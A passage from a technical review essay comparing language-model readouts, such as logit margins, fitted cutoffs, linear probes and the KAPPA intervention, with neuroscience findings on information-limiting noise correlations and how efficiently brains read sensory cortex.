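| Forced YES or NO, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Fitted cutoff, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
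| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

When answering freely, the 8B model did worse than the 4B model because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. It answered 93.7% of the rest correctly. Its readout was fine, but scoring only the free answers would have underestimated it.

In the 4B model, u and the probe's direction both separated valid from invalid trials with a d′ of 3.74. The probe still correctly classified 63.4% of the 82 trials the model got wrong. Its overall accuracy was 95.0%, less than two points above the model's, so it must also have missed about 30 trials the model got right.

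The researchers then varied the prompt for five models from three families, using three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two option orders. In the 90 combinations of model and prompt whose labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93) and was at chance beyond about two standard deviations. The margin's AUC varied much less than accuracy did, so most of the effect of wording came from the cutoff. For the 4B model, fitting the cutoff reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts from 10.7 percentage points to 2.2.

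Refusals show a similar pattern. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, affected how readily models refused more than how well their refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones. By contrast, in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model samples its words, changed both ranking and cutoff.

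#### Reversed labels

The other 30 combinations used arbitrary letters as answers, such as B if the conclusion followed and A if it didn't. With one option order, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones in about 97% of pairs. The information was nearly intact but had the wrong sign, so moving the cutoff did not raise accuracy above about 50%.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) points to a possible cause. The researchers tested two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on questions with four options. Soon after a model read the last option, a probe could identify which option it would choose, but the letter of that option became decodable only later, near the point of answering. When the researchers shuffled the letters and left the options in place, the early signal still followed the position of the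 chosen option. The models therefore seem to choose an answer before attaching a letter to it. An error in attaching the letter could reverse a correct judgment, but Wong and colleagues used different questions and did not test this explanation on the logic task.

### The maze task

A false conclusion can sound wrong, so Villuri and colleagues designed a second task in which the candidate answer alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model must determine whether a stated final position is correct. Each false position was the true endpoint of another trial, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

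Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, even though the probe trained on 1,600 trials. With so little to recover, neither a new cutoff nor a better readout direction would help much. The result also shows that the probing method does not always find a large gap when a model gives the same answer every time.

On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Villuri and colleagues describe this as a smaller version of the pattern in the logic task, but the cutoff explanation fits it less well. The probe's lead was 0.118, compared with 0.076 on the logic task. Converting the AUCs to d′ with the bell-curve assumption gives 0.31 for the margin and 0.76 for the probe, so the readout captured only about 17% of the probe's information. Even the best cutoff would leave most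 of that information out of the answers. The cutoff mattered more in the 1.7B model, whose margin had an AUC of 0.799 on the maze task. There, a fitted cutoff raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

### Rankings below chance

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, argues that the cutoff explanation is incomplete because a misplaced cutoff can hide a good ranking but cannot reverse it. He asked models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether a person or an AI had written various German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Linear probes separated the two kinds of author well, with median d′ values corresponding to AUCs of about 0.83 for the chats, 0.97 for the newspaper articles and over 0.99 for the summaries.

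The models' own margins often separated human from AI texts no better than chance, or worse. On the newspaper texts, the chat version of Qwen3-8B had an AUC of about 0.18, meaning it usually preferred the answer "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. Like the model in the logic task, many of these models gave nearly every text the same answer, but moving their cutoffs would not have helped.

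The reversal probably comes from using the same cues for every kind of text. Several models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI writing, but in the chats they were signs of human writing. Even a probe fitted to the newspaper texts ranked the chats in reverse. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on the newspaper texts and textbook summaries but became reversed on the chats. A readout can therefore be accurate on the material it was trained on and systematically wrong on other material.

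Worked examples in the prompt recentered the margins and also improved the ranking. With 16 labelled examples, the ranking improved reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chats and 4 of 6 on the summaries. Two examples hardly helped.

A classifier that counted words matched or beat the probes, so the information is not unique to the models. But the experiment does show that training can improve or worsen the readout of such information. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, lowered the average d′ of the authorship answers by 0.34. On a different task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected the answers of several base models from which probes had already decoded the truth almost perfectly.

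### Knowledge and prediction subspaces

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, attribute most of this gap to the readout direction. They fitted two probes to the hidden state at the end of a multiple-choice prompt. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. Each probe has one weight vector per option, and these vectors span a small subspace of the hidden state.

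In Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the knowledge probe was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the model on TruthfulQA. On tests of general knowledge, the gap was usually close to zero. For example, the probe was 0.2 points more accurate in both models on the science and mathematics part of MMLU.

#### Measuring the misalignment

To compare the two subspaces, the researchers computed the principal angles between them. If the columns of Q_K and Q_P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the knowledge and prediction subspaces, the angles satisfy

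cos θᵢ = σᵢ(Q_Kᵀ Q_P)

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the matrix. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means that a direction in one is perpendicular to the other. The average angle was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and approached 90° in the late layers. Two random subspaces would average about 88.7°.

A second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how the two subspaces arrange the same set of questions. A value of 1 means the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and scale. CKA was between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with 0.2 or less for random subspaces, so the two signals were related even where their directions were almost perpendicular. Park and colleagues give a simpler comparison in their conference slides, where the two probes' scores for an option correlated at 0.61 to 0.68 on benchmarks with large gaps and 0.97 to 0.99 on those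 with small gaps.

#### The KAPPA intervention

KAPPA changes the hidden state so that the prediction probe's scores agree with the knowledge probe's. Let k be the knowledge probe's scores, p the prediction probe's scores and W_P the prediction probe's weights. The new hidden state is

h′ = h + W_P (W_Pᵀ W_P)⁻¹ (αk − p)

This is the smallest change that makes the prediction scores equal αk, and it leaves everything outside the prediction subspace unchanged. With α = 1, the prediction scores equal k. In their main experiments, Park and colleagues set α to 30 when changing one layer and 10 when changing several, so that the knowledge probe's preferences had a much stronger effect.

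The results below show how applying KAPPA to six layers changed accuracy. BBQ-Age tests for age stereotypes, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, given here in multiple-choice form.

| | Model alone | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama, BBQ-Age | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
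| Qwen, BBQ-Age | 83.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 47.8% | 49.2% | 50.3% |

On TruthfulQA, KAPPA closed about 86% of the gap in Llama but only 25% in Qwen. Some of the benefit carried over to questions without options. A one-layer intervention using the subspaces from the multiple-choice version raised Qwen's accuracy on free answers to TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2%. On GSM8K, where free answers were already 91.6% correct, accuracy fell slightly to 90.7%.

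### Cutoff or direction?

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of the missing information has already reached the output and can be recovered just by changing the cutoff. Park and colleagues argue that the hidden states carry the right answer in directions that the model's choice does not depend on, so correcting the choice requires access to those states. Both can be right about their own tasks, but each explanation has trouble with some of the other's evidence.

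In multiple-choice questions, a preference for particular letters would act like a misplaced cutoff. To guard against this, Park and colleagues tested 32 prompt formats, kept the one that gave the most balanced choices, and presented each question with its options in several orders. A simple letter bias is therefore unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

A model can also favor or avoid a certain kind of answer, wherever it appears in the list. About half of the BBQ questions call for "undetermined", because the text doesn't contain enough information. Llama chose that option only 13% to 27% of the time, while the knowledge probe chose it 38% to 51% of the time. Balancing the letters would not remove this bias. Adding a constant to the score of every "undetermined" option might, and if it did, a misplaced cutoff would explain much of the BBQ gap.

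An angle near 90° does not show that a readout has missed information because, as in brains, very different weights can extract similar information when many dimensions vary together. In the 4B model that Villuri and colleagues tested, the cosine between u and the line joining the average valid and invalid hidden states was 0.26, an angle of about 75°, yet u separated the two classes as well as the probe did.

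Park and colleagues also report that benchmarks with larger angles had larger gaps. Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama but 0.619 and not statistically significant for Qwen. Some correlation is expected because both probes read the same hidden states and differ only in their training labels. They should therefore be more similar on benchmarks where the model's choices are mostly correct.

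KAPPA's gains don't show why the model makes errors either, because the method writes the knowledge probe's answer into a part of the hidden state that affects the model's choice. This would help whenever the probe was more accurate than the model, whatever caused the model's errors. When the probe is less accurate, the method can lower the model's accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen3-14B was right 63.5% of the time and its knowledge probe 56.6%, and a one-layer KAPPA intervention reduced the model's accuracy to 53.0%.

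A direct test would run both analyses on the same questions. Researchers could fit a correction for each letter and each type of answer using only the model's output scores, then compare it on new questions with probes of the final hidden state and a middle layer. If the correction matched both probes, the problem would be the cutoff. If only the final-state probe did better, u would be missing information available in that state. If only the middle-layer probe did better, the later layers would have lost the information or made it harder to extract. All three methods would need the same labelled examples, because training on thousands of labelled prompts gives the knowledge probe an advantage over an uncorrected model.

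The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark. Of the benchmarks Park and colleagues used, only TruthfulQA showed a gap of about 20 points in both Qwen and Llama. Armstrong and colleagues suspected that something in the wording of TruthfulQA's true answers helps probes.

### Beyond 8 billion parameters

The verification study tested models only up to 8 billion parameters and suggests that larger scale removes the misplaced cutoff. Results from larger models are more mixed. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured ranking and cutoff separately in 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

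Each question described a physical situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asked whether using the tool was wise. A fixed rule gave each action a score E for how much closer it would bring the situation to normal. The researchers then fitted each model's rate of YES answers with the curve

P(YES) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(E − τ)))

where a measures how strongly the answers depend on the evidence and τ is the cutoff. The correct cutoff is zero.

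Larger models within a family usually had a higher value of a. In Qwen3, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The cutoff was also often closer to zero in the larger models of a family, but size did not determine it overall. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had cutoffs of 2.18 and −1.10, so the first recommended action too rarely and the second too often. Of the 21 models whose cutoffs the researchers could estimate well with reasoning turned off, 18 answered YES too rarely.

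Some of the models' apparent reluctance to recommend action was a preference for the word "No". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no answer combines a judgment with a preference for a word and for a position in the list. Dong and colleagues separated the word from the judgment by also asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" favored using it. A preference for "No" explained nearly all of the apparent reluctance in four of the 16 models they tested this way. The other 12 remained reluctant to recommend action.

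The researchers also moved the cutoff on its own, first by adding a fixed direction to the hidden states and then by training models to imitate their own altered answers. The training shifted the cutoff without significantly changing *a*. The experiment shows that misplaced cutoffs persist in larger models, but because it compares answers with a computed score, it does not show how much of a probe's advantage they explain.

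The gap also persists in larger models. Park and colleagues found that the knowledge probe's lead on TruthfulQA shrank from 22.2 points in Qwen3-4B to 14.2 at 14 billion parameters and 9.6 at 32 billion. Ding and Zhang's probes outperformed a 72-billion-parameter model's Yes and No answers.

Researchers can usually see only the output of commercial models. In a pilot study, Laubrock gave four of these models the German chat messages. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 14% of its own messages as AI under any prompt. Yet its confidence ratings tended to rank AI messages above human ones, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt. This is the pattern a misplaced cutoff would produce, here in a far more capable model than Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-5.4-mini, a much smaller model than Opus, had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34, which means it tended to rank human messages above AI ones.

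### What exact weights make possible

Researchers have little uncertainty about a language model's last step compared with the brain's. They can calculate without choice correlations how efficiently u reads the final hidden state, and they can rerun the same input after changing a single number in the model. The weights also stay fixed once training ends, whereas synapses keep changing.

This certainty does not extend to the middle layers, where the readout consists of all the remaining layers and the hidden states of many tokens. The prediction probe that Park and colleagues fitted to a middle layer estimates the readout from the model's choices, much as the decoder that Ni and colleagues fitted to monkeys estimates it from theirs. Both can be misled because a direction can predict a choice without influencing it, just as a neuron with no weight in the readout can have a high choice correlation.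 KAPPA changes the model's answers by changing the hidden state within the prediction subspace, so at least some directions in that subspace influence the answers, though others may have no effect.

A cutoff misplaced by 4.6 standard deviations would also be surprising in a trained animal. A mouse that always licked the left spout would miss half of its rewards and could soon learn to try the right one. A language model given a new question format gets no such feedback unless the prompt includes worked examples. Misplaced cutoffs are therefore a much more plausible explanation for a model's poor answers in an unfamiliar format than for the perceptual thresholds of monkeys that have practiced a task for months.

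## Correlated noise in brains and its counterpart in networks

Even an animal that weights its neurons well can perform poorly if those neurons share noise. Neurons in one area receive many of the same inputs, so their responses to a repeated stimulus tend to rise and fall together. Averaging over more neurons does not remove this shared variation. How much it matters depends on the pattern of the noise. Suppose half of a population prefers leftward motion and the other half rightward. If both halves become more active on some trials, a readout can remove the shared noise by subtracting one half's activity from the other's.

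Subtraction fails if the noise raises the activity of the leftward neurons and lowers that of the rightward ones, because a real leftward change in the stimulus has the same effect. Neuroscientists call this kind of noise correlation an information-limiting correlation, or a differential correlation.

### A cap on information

Let f′ again list how fast each neuron's average response changes with the stimulus. The noise covariance can then be split into two parts:

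Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ

The second part is the noise that would arise if the stimulus jittered from trial to trial with variance ε. Σ₀ contains all other noise, shared or not.

As before, scale the readout weights so that w·f′ = 1. The variance of the readout is then

wᵀΣw = wᵀΣ₀w + ε(w·f′)² = wᵀΣ₀w + ε

Every readout pays the same extra ε, whatever its weights. The best weights can reduce the first term only to 1/I₀, where I₀ is the information that the population would carry without the limiting noise. Information is the inverse of the smallest variance, so

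1/I = 1/I₀ + ε, which gives I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

However large I₀ becomes, I never exceeds 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, the cap is 100. An I₀ of 100 gives an I of 50, and an I₀ of 10,000 gives only about 99.

*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) proves that if the information in random samples from a fixed population rises toward a finite limit as the samples grow, the covariance must contain a differential correlation, with ε equal to one divided by the limit. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2021) extends the formula to nonlinear readouts, which use squares, products and other functions of neural activity, and shows that decoding more of these functions cannot reduce the variance of an estimate below ε.

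The correlations that produce the cap can be tiny. Suppose that each neuron's average response changes by 0.1 per degree of tilt and that its own noise has a variance of 1. Each neuron then adds 0.01 to I₀. With ε = 0.01, the limiting noise gives two neurons with the same preference a correlation of only about 0.0001, but its effect grows with the population:

| Neurons | I₀ | I | Threshold without limiting noise | Actual threshold |
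|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.32° | 0.33° |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.10° | 0.14° |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 0.03° | 0.10° |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 0.01° | 0.10° |

(The thresholds are 1/√I, the difference in tilt at which d′ is 1.) Measuring pairs of neurons would not reveal this noise. With 300 trials, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.06 in either direction, hundreds of times larger than the correlation this noise produces. Researchers therefore look for the noise's effect on large populations.

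We should expect some noise of this kind because, as Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues point out, cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population and inherit its noise along with its signal. If a few cells in the eye respond as though a line were tilted slightly more than it is, the cortex processes that error in the same way as a real tilt, and adding cortical neurons makes more copies of the error.

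### The same cap for decoder and animal

Information-limiting noise restricts a decoder and an animal equally if both read the same population, so it cannot by itself create a gap between their performance. But if a researcher's estimate of the decodable information leaves out this noise, a gap can appear where none exists.

Researchers who record neurons one at a time and then combine them as if their noise were independent are estimating I₀ instead of I. In the example with 100,000 neurons, they would predict a threshold of 0.03°, but even an animal with a perfect readout would have a threshold of 0.10°. The animal would seem to waste about 90% of its information, although that information never existed.

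Simultaneous recordings can be misleading in the same way if they include too few neurons. At 1,000 neurons, the limiting noise removes only 9% of the information, so information appears to grow almost linearly with the number of neurons. Extending that line to 100,000 neurons would overestimate the information tenfold.

The shared noise in Σ₀ can produce a real gap, because a readout needs suitable weights to cancel it. In the earlier two-neuron example, equal weights raised the threshold by a factor of 2.2. Bad weights raise the threshold by less when there is also information-limiting noise. Suppose the best weights reduce the removable noise to a variance of 0.0001 and a cruder readout reduces it only to 0.001. Without limiting noise, the crude readout's threshold is 3.2 times as high. If limiting noise adds a variance of ε = 0.01 to both, the totals become 0.0101 and 0.011, and the thresholds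 differ by only about 4%.

Yang and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. Once they limited the information, a decoder that ignored correlations performed almost optimally, but one with the wrong sign on 40% of its weights could still perform badly. They also show how to estimate a readout's efficiency from choices. Plotting choice correlations against the values an optimal readout would produce gives a slope of roughly ε/σ², where σ² is the variance of the animal's estimate. A slope near 1 means nearly all the variance comes from noise that no readout could remove.

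This is why it matters so much whether information in sensory cortex saturates. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues fitted two models of heading perception to the same monkeys and got efficiencies of less than 1% and about 80%, mainly because the models differed on whether information saturates.

### Evidence that information saturates

Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, recorded 1,031 to 2,191 cells at once in each of five mice as the mice watched moving stripes tilted 30° to either side of vertical. The researchers used (d′)², which is proportional to information, to measure how well a linear decoder separated the two stimuli. When they shuffled each cell's responses among trials with the same stimulus, which removes noise correlations, (d′)² rose linearly as they added cells. In the unshuffled data, it leveled off beyond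 about 1,000 cells.

The largest pattern of shared noise was about ten times as strong as any other, but it was nearly perpendicular to the difference between the stimuli, so it barely impaired decoding. A much weaker pattern limited the decoder because it lined up with that difference. A decoder that ignored correlations did almost as well as the best one, as the formula predicts when limiting noise dominates.

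Five other mice saw stripes tilted only 6° either way. The decoder's d′ approached 2.5, which implies that stripes tilted by ±2.4° would be just distinguishable. The researchers derived almost the same figure, ±2.3°, from behavioral measurements of mouse visual acuity. They say the close agreement is probably a coincidence. Few studies have measured orientation thresholds in mice directly, and those used different stimuli.

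Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded fewer neurons, 273 to 386 per session, in four mice over 16 sessions. The mice watched faint stripes drift in one of eight directions. Information again grew more slowly than the number of neurons, and shuffling the trials restored linear growth. The researchers assumed that each neuron adds the same amount c to I₀, which turns the formula into

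1/I_N = 1/(cN) + 1/I_∞

where I_N is the information in N neurons and I_∞ is the limit. Plotting 1/I_N against 1/N should give a straight line, and the line should cross the vertical axis above zero if information saturates. It did so in every session.

By this formula, a population reaches half the information limit at N = I_∞/c neurons and 95% of it at 19 times that number. Kafashan and colleagues estimated that reaching 95% requires tens of thousands of neurons, well below the hundreds of thousands in the mouse's primary visual cortex. But this estimate extrapolates far beyond their recordings, which averaged 329 neurons. If 38,000 neurons were needed to reach 95%, a recording of 329 would contain only about 14% of the limit.

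The two laboratories' results are more similar than they appear. Rumyantsev and colleagues estimated that saturation is detectable only in populations of at least roughly 800 to 1,500 cells. By the formula they fitted, a population of that size carries only two thirds of the information limit, and reaching 95% would take about 7,600 to 14,000 cells.

Kafashan and colleagues also tested whether the limit depends on the stimulus, as it should if the cortex inherits the limit from the eye. In two more mice, they raised the contrast of the stripes from 10% to 25%. The recorded neurons carried more information for most pairs of directions in four sessions, and the estimated limit rose in three of those sessions. In the main experiment, one typical population would have distinguished directions about 15° apart with 80% accuracy. Published behavioral thresholds for mice range from 6.6° to 40°, which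 suggests no large gap between neural and behavioral precision. However, the behavioral experiments used different stimuli, and the range is wide enough to be consistent with many conclusions.

Montijn, Liu and colleagues, in *Strong information-limiting correlations in early visual areas*, developed a test for limiting noise that needs only hundreds of neurons and trials. The test works because the direction f′ must lie mostly within the few largest patterns of shared noise if limiting noise is strong. From recordings in the primary visual cortex of awake monkeys, they estimated that the whole population could support thresholds of 0.47° to 1.20°, compared with typical behavioral thresholds of 1° to 2°.

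They conclude that the rest of the brain reads the visual cortex efficiently, but the ranges allow a good deal of inefficiency. A monkey with a threshold of 2° and a cortex capable of 0.47° would use only about an eighteenth of the information, while one with a threshold of 1° would be at the limit.

### Evidence that it keeps growing

The much larger recordings by Stringer and colleagues showed no clear plateau in mice. Moosavi and colleagues reanalyzed five of them, each with 17,631 to 21,469 neurons, to ask whether one would appear in an even larger population. They split the information into contributions from separate patterns of noise:

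I = Σᵢ |f′|² cos²θᵢ / λᵢ

Here λᵢ is the strength of the i-th noise pattern and θᵢ is the angle between that pattern and f′. The signal strength |f′|² grows in proportion to the number of neurons. If a pattern's noise grows at the same rate, that pattern's contribution to the information stops increasing. Information can still grow without limit if enough of the signal lies in patterns whose noise grows more slowly.

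In the mice, the strongest noise patterns overlapped with the signal, but not enough to cap the information. An exponent γ measures this overlap and is larger when the signal is more concentrated in the noisiest patterns. In one mouse, γ was 1.415, and a cap would have required more than 1.859. Information in that mouse should grow with the number of neurons N as N^0.517, so ten times as many neurons would carry 3.3 times the information and lower the threshold by about 45%. The result was the same in all five mice, including after a correction for the limited number of trials.

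Moosavi and colleagues also question the evidence for saturation. Rumyantsev and colleagues had far fewer trials than cells, so they reduced each recording to the five dimensions that best separated the stimuli. Moosavi and colleagues applied that method to simulated neurons whose information has no upper limit, and it still produced a plateau, because the discarded dimensions held the information that would have kept growing.

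A good fit to I₀/(1 + εI₀) does not prove saturation either. I₀ is unknown and may grow more slowly than the number of neurons, so a saturating curve can fit a limited range of data even if information never saturates. This concern also applies to Kafashan and colleagues, who assumed that I₀ grows linearly. That assumption fitted better than the alternatives they tested, but they had at most 386 neurons per recording to distinguish between them.

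Both sides accept that a brain carries finite information, since the eye supplies a limited amount and the visual cortex has a limited number of cells. They disagree about whether noise correlations impose a limit well before those do. The experiments also differed in contrast, motion and the size of the difference to be judged, any of which could change the answer.

The dispute matters less than one might expect for the largest gap between decoders and animals. A decoder reached a threshold of 0.35° using about 20,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, so limiting noise in those neurons cannot have set a higher threshold. Noise that limited the threshold to 20°, as in mice, would need a standard deviation nearly 60 times that of noise that limited it to 0.35°. Noise that enters later, between the visual cortex and the choice, could still limit mice to 20°, but the visual cortex would then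 not be short of information.

### Correlations that accompany better performance

In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) found that redundancy increased as two monkeys learned to tell horizontal from vertical patterns, and one diagonal from the other. Electrodes recorded from visual area V4 over several weeks of learning. Redundancy here is the information in the shuffled data minus the information in the real data. If shared noise only removed information, learning should have reduced that noise.

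Redundancy was close to zero at the start of training. By the end, neurons shared about half of their individual information with other recorded neurons. Information-limiting correlations were stronger in sessions with better performance (rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.74 across the four combinations of monkey and task).

The recorded population did not lose information as this happened. Individual neurons became more informative, so the information in the shuffled data, I₀, rose faster than the information in the real data. Part of the increase in I₀ came from neurons gaining information that other neurons also carried, which makes it harder to use I₀ as a baseline for how much information the brain had before correlations reduced it.

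The researchers attribute the result to feedback. They propose that neurons in the visual cortex combine input from the eye with expectations sent back from later areas, and that during the task these expectations spread information about the pattern among neurons. A simulation of this idea predicted that the total information in the full population would fall slightly, while small groups of neurons would carry more. That would help a later area that receives input from only some of the population.

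Much of the redundancy depended on performing the task. Late in training, the same neurons were less redundant when the same kind of stimulus was viewed passively, and the difference was significant in three of the four cases. The recordings at the center of the saturation dispute all came from mice that were viewing passively, so the noise in them may differ from the noise that affects a trained animal's choices.

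The result is compatible with the usual finding, which Ni and colleagues set out to explain, that noise correlations fall as performance improves. That finding concerns the average correlation between neurons, which did not change consistently as the monkeys learned. The limiting part is so small that it can grow without affecting the average much.

#### Consistent signals in parietal cortex

Correlations may also affect how well the brain turns information into a choice. Evidence for this comes from mice running through virtual mazes, recorded in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in turning evidence into decisions. In one task, the mice had to report where a sound came from, and in another, they had to accumulate visual evidence as they ran. In both tasks, the correlations reduced the information a decoder could extract about the stimulus. In the sound task, removing them by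 shuffling raised the accuracy of a decoder that combined activity at two moments from about 60% to 63%.

Correlations were stronger on correct trials, though they should have been weaker if information were all that mattered. The reason seems to be that the mice relied more on the parietal signal when it was consistent, meaning that two groups of neurons, or the same neurons at two moments, pointed to the same answer. When the signal was consistent, mice chose correctly more often if the decoded answer was right and made more errors if it was wrong.

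Correlations make signals agree more often, but on wrong answers as well as right ones, so they do not necessarily improve behavior. In a model fitted to the mice's choices, the estimated gain in converting signals into choices outweighed the lost information. The gain may occur because synchronized spikes are more likely to make the next neuron fire. The effect was much smaller in the auditory cortex, so it may be specific to areas closer to the decision.

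The estimate is indirect, because no one altered the correlations and tested whether choices changed. But mice detect artificially triggered brain activity more easily when the spikes are more synchronous, even at the same overall firing rate. If the parietal result holds, shuffled activity that improves a decoder's score may be harder for the mouse to use.

### From trial noise to nuisance variables

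Language models have no counterpart to most of this noise. A trained model performs the same operations each time it reads the same prompt, so it produces the same hidden states, apart from tiny rounding differences. Repeating a question 1,000 times would give 1,000 copies of the same hidden state at its last token, with no covariance to measure.

Hidden states still vary between questions that have the same right answer. Yang and colleagues provide a way to connect this variation to noise in brains. They distinguish internal noise, which remains when everything about the stimulus is fixed, from variation caused by nuisance variables, such as the lighting when one judges the color of a surface. Noise correlations describe shared internal noise. Yang and colleagues use the term "nuisance correlations" for those that appear when the relevant variable is fixed and the rest of the stimulus varies.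 If the question is whether a conclusion follows from its premises, the nuisance variables include the topic, wording and length of the argument.

Nuisance variation can matter more than internal noise even in a brain. Yang and colleagues analyzed recordings from the primary visual cortex of two monkeys judging whether the orientation of a striped patch came from a narrow or a wide range. A patch tilted far to either side suggests the wide range, so orientation is a nuisance variable, and a good readout must use something like the square of the neural responses.

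The researchers calculated how closely each neuron's response, and squares and products of responses, should track the monkey's choices under an optimal readout. The measured values correlated with these predictions at 0.53 to 0.83. Shuffling the internal noise preserved this relationship, but shuffling the nuisance variation reduced the correlations for squares and products to between 0.04 and 0.11. The shared variation that connected these nonlinear signals to choices therefore came from the stimuli. A language model also has shared variation that comes from its inputs.

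A nuisance variable can also hide information from a linear decoder. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model neuron that responds to an edge at a certain angle. Swapping the light and dark sides of the edge reverses the sign of the neuron's response. If both versions are equally common, the average response is zero at every angle, and only the size of the response reveals the orientation. Similarly, in the Othello network described earlier, a black piece belongs to the current player on black's turn but to the opponent on white's turn. This explains why linear probes for black and white did much worse than probes for the player's own pieces.

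### A cap across prompts

The formula for limiting noise also applies to hidden states if f′ is the difference between the average hidden states for the two right answers and Σ is the covariance of hidden states across prompts that share a right answer. Variation in topic or wording limits a linear probe if it moves the hidden state along f′ and the probe can't use other dimensions to subtract it.

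Suppose the right answer shifts one hidden dimension by 2, the topic shifts it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2, and all other variation has a standard deviation of 1. Within a single topic, d′ is 2 and the best cutoff gives 84% accuracy. Across topics, the variance rises from 1 to 5, d′ falls to 0.89, and accuracy drops to 67%. This is the same cap as before, with I₀ = 4 and ε = 1, so I = 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, which is the square of the across-topic d′.

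Adding a second dimension raises the probe's accuracy to 77%. The topic shifts this dimension by the same amount, but the answer does not affect it, and it has its own independent variation of the same size. The probe can therefore use it to subtract part of the topic's effect. If the second dimension reflected the topic perfectly, the probe could recover the full 84%.

A researcher who fitted and tested a probe on one topic would therefore get 84%, even if no single linear readout could do better than 67% or 77% across all topics. The model has to handle every topic, so it might appear not to use information that only a probe fitted to one topic can read. This is the closest equivalent in networks to pooling neurons as if they were independent, because both estimates leave out variation that the system has to handle. Testing probes on new topics and structures, as Villuri and colleagues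 did with structures, exposes much of this problem.

Another example is the shift in average logit margin between differently worded prompts. The margin alone is not enough to distinguish a shift caused by wording from a change in the evidence. But the rest of the hidden state may encode which wording the prompt used, and a readout with access to it could correct for the shift.

#### Where the comparison breaks down

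The limit on decodable information in a brain can reflect information that is permanently lost. If noise in the eye makes a line look slightly tilted, no later processing can establish that it was upright. By contrast, when a network is given a logic problem, the text completely determines whether the conclusion follows. Varied wording can make the answer hard for a linear probe to find in a particular layer, but it doesn't remove the answer from the input. A probe that reaches a firm limit may therefore improve at a later layer or with a nonlinear function, provided that the network has computed what is needed.

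Factual questions are different because the text does not contain the answer. If the model did not learn the fact in training, its hidden states may not separate right answers from wrong ones. Reducing nuisance variation would not help in that case, because the signal is missing.

Researchers can also record every dimension of a hidden state in one run, so they don't have to guess what unrecorded units would add. The dispute over saturation in the visual cortex has no direct equivalent here, because it comes largely from extrapolating to unrecorded neurons. But researchers studying networks face the same shortage of trials. A hidden state can have thousands of dimensions, and with fewer prompts than dimensions the measured covariance has no inverse, so they cannot calculate the best weights without extra assumptions. Kafashan and colleagues repeated each stimulus at least as many times as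 they had neurons for much the same reason.

With enough prompts, the shuffling test could also be used on networks. Researchers could shuffle each hidden dimension separately among prompts with the same right answer, refit the probe, and measure the change in its accuracy. A large rise would mean that shared variation across prompts was limiting the probe. If accuracy fell, the probe must have been using the correlations to cancel nuisance variation. Testing the model's readout direction u on the same shuffled data, without refitting it, would show whether its trained weights exploit those correlations.

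If limiting variation caused most of the errors, any two good readouts would fail on the same prompts, because both would receive the same misleading signal. In the 4-billion-parameter model tested on logic problems, the probe was right on most of the trials that the equally good readout direction got wrong. Both can have been wrong on at most about 30 of the 1,200 trials. Limiting variation could explain those errors, but most of the model's mistakes must have another cause.

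### Random sampling of answers

Language models have one source of true randomness, the sampling of output tokens. If there are two possible answers and the right one's logit is higher by 1, the usual sampling settings give it a probability of 73%. The model will then answer wrongly on 27% of attempts, even though its hidden state is the same each time and the right answer is always the most probable.

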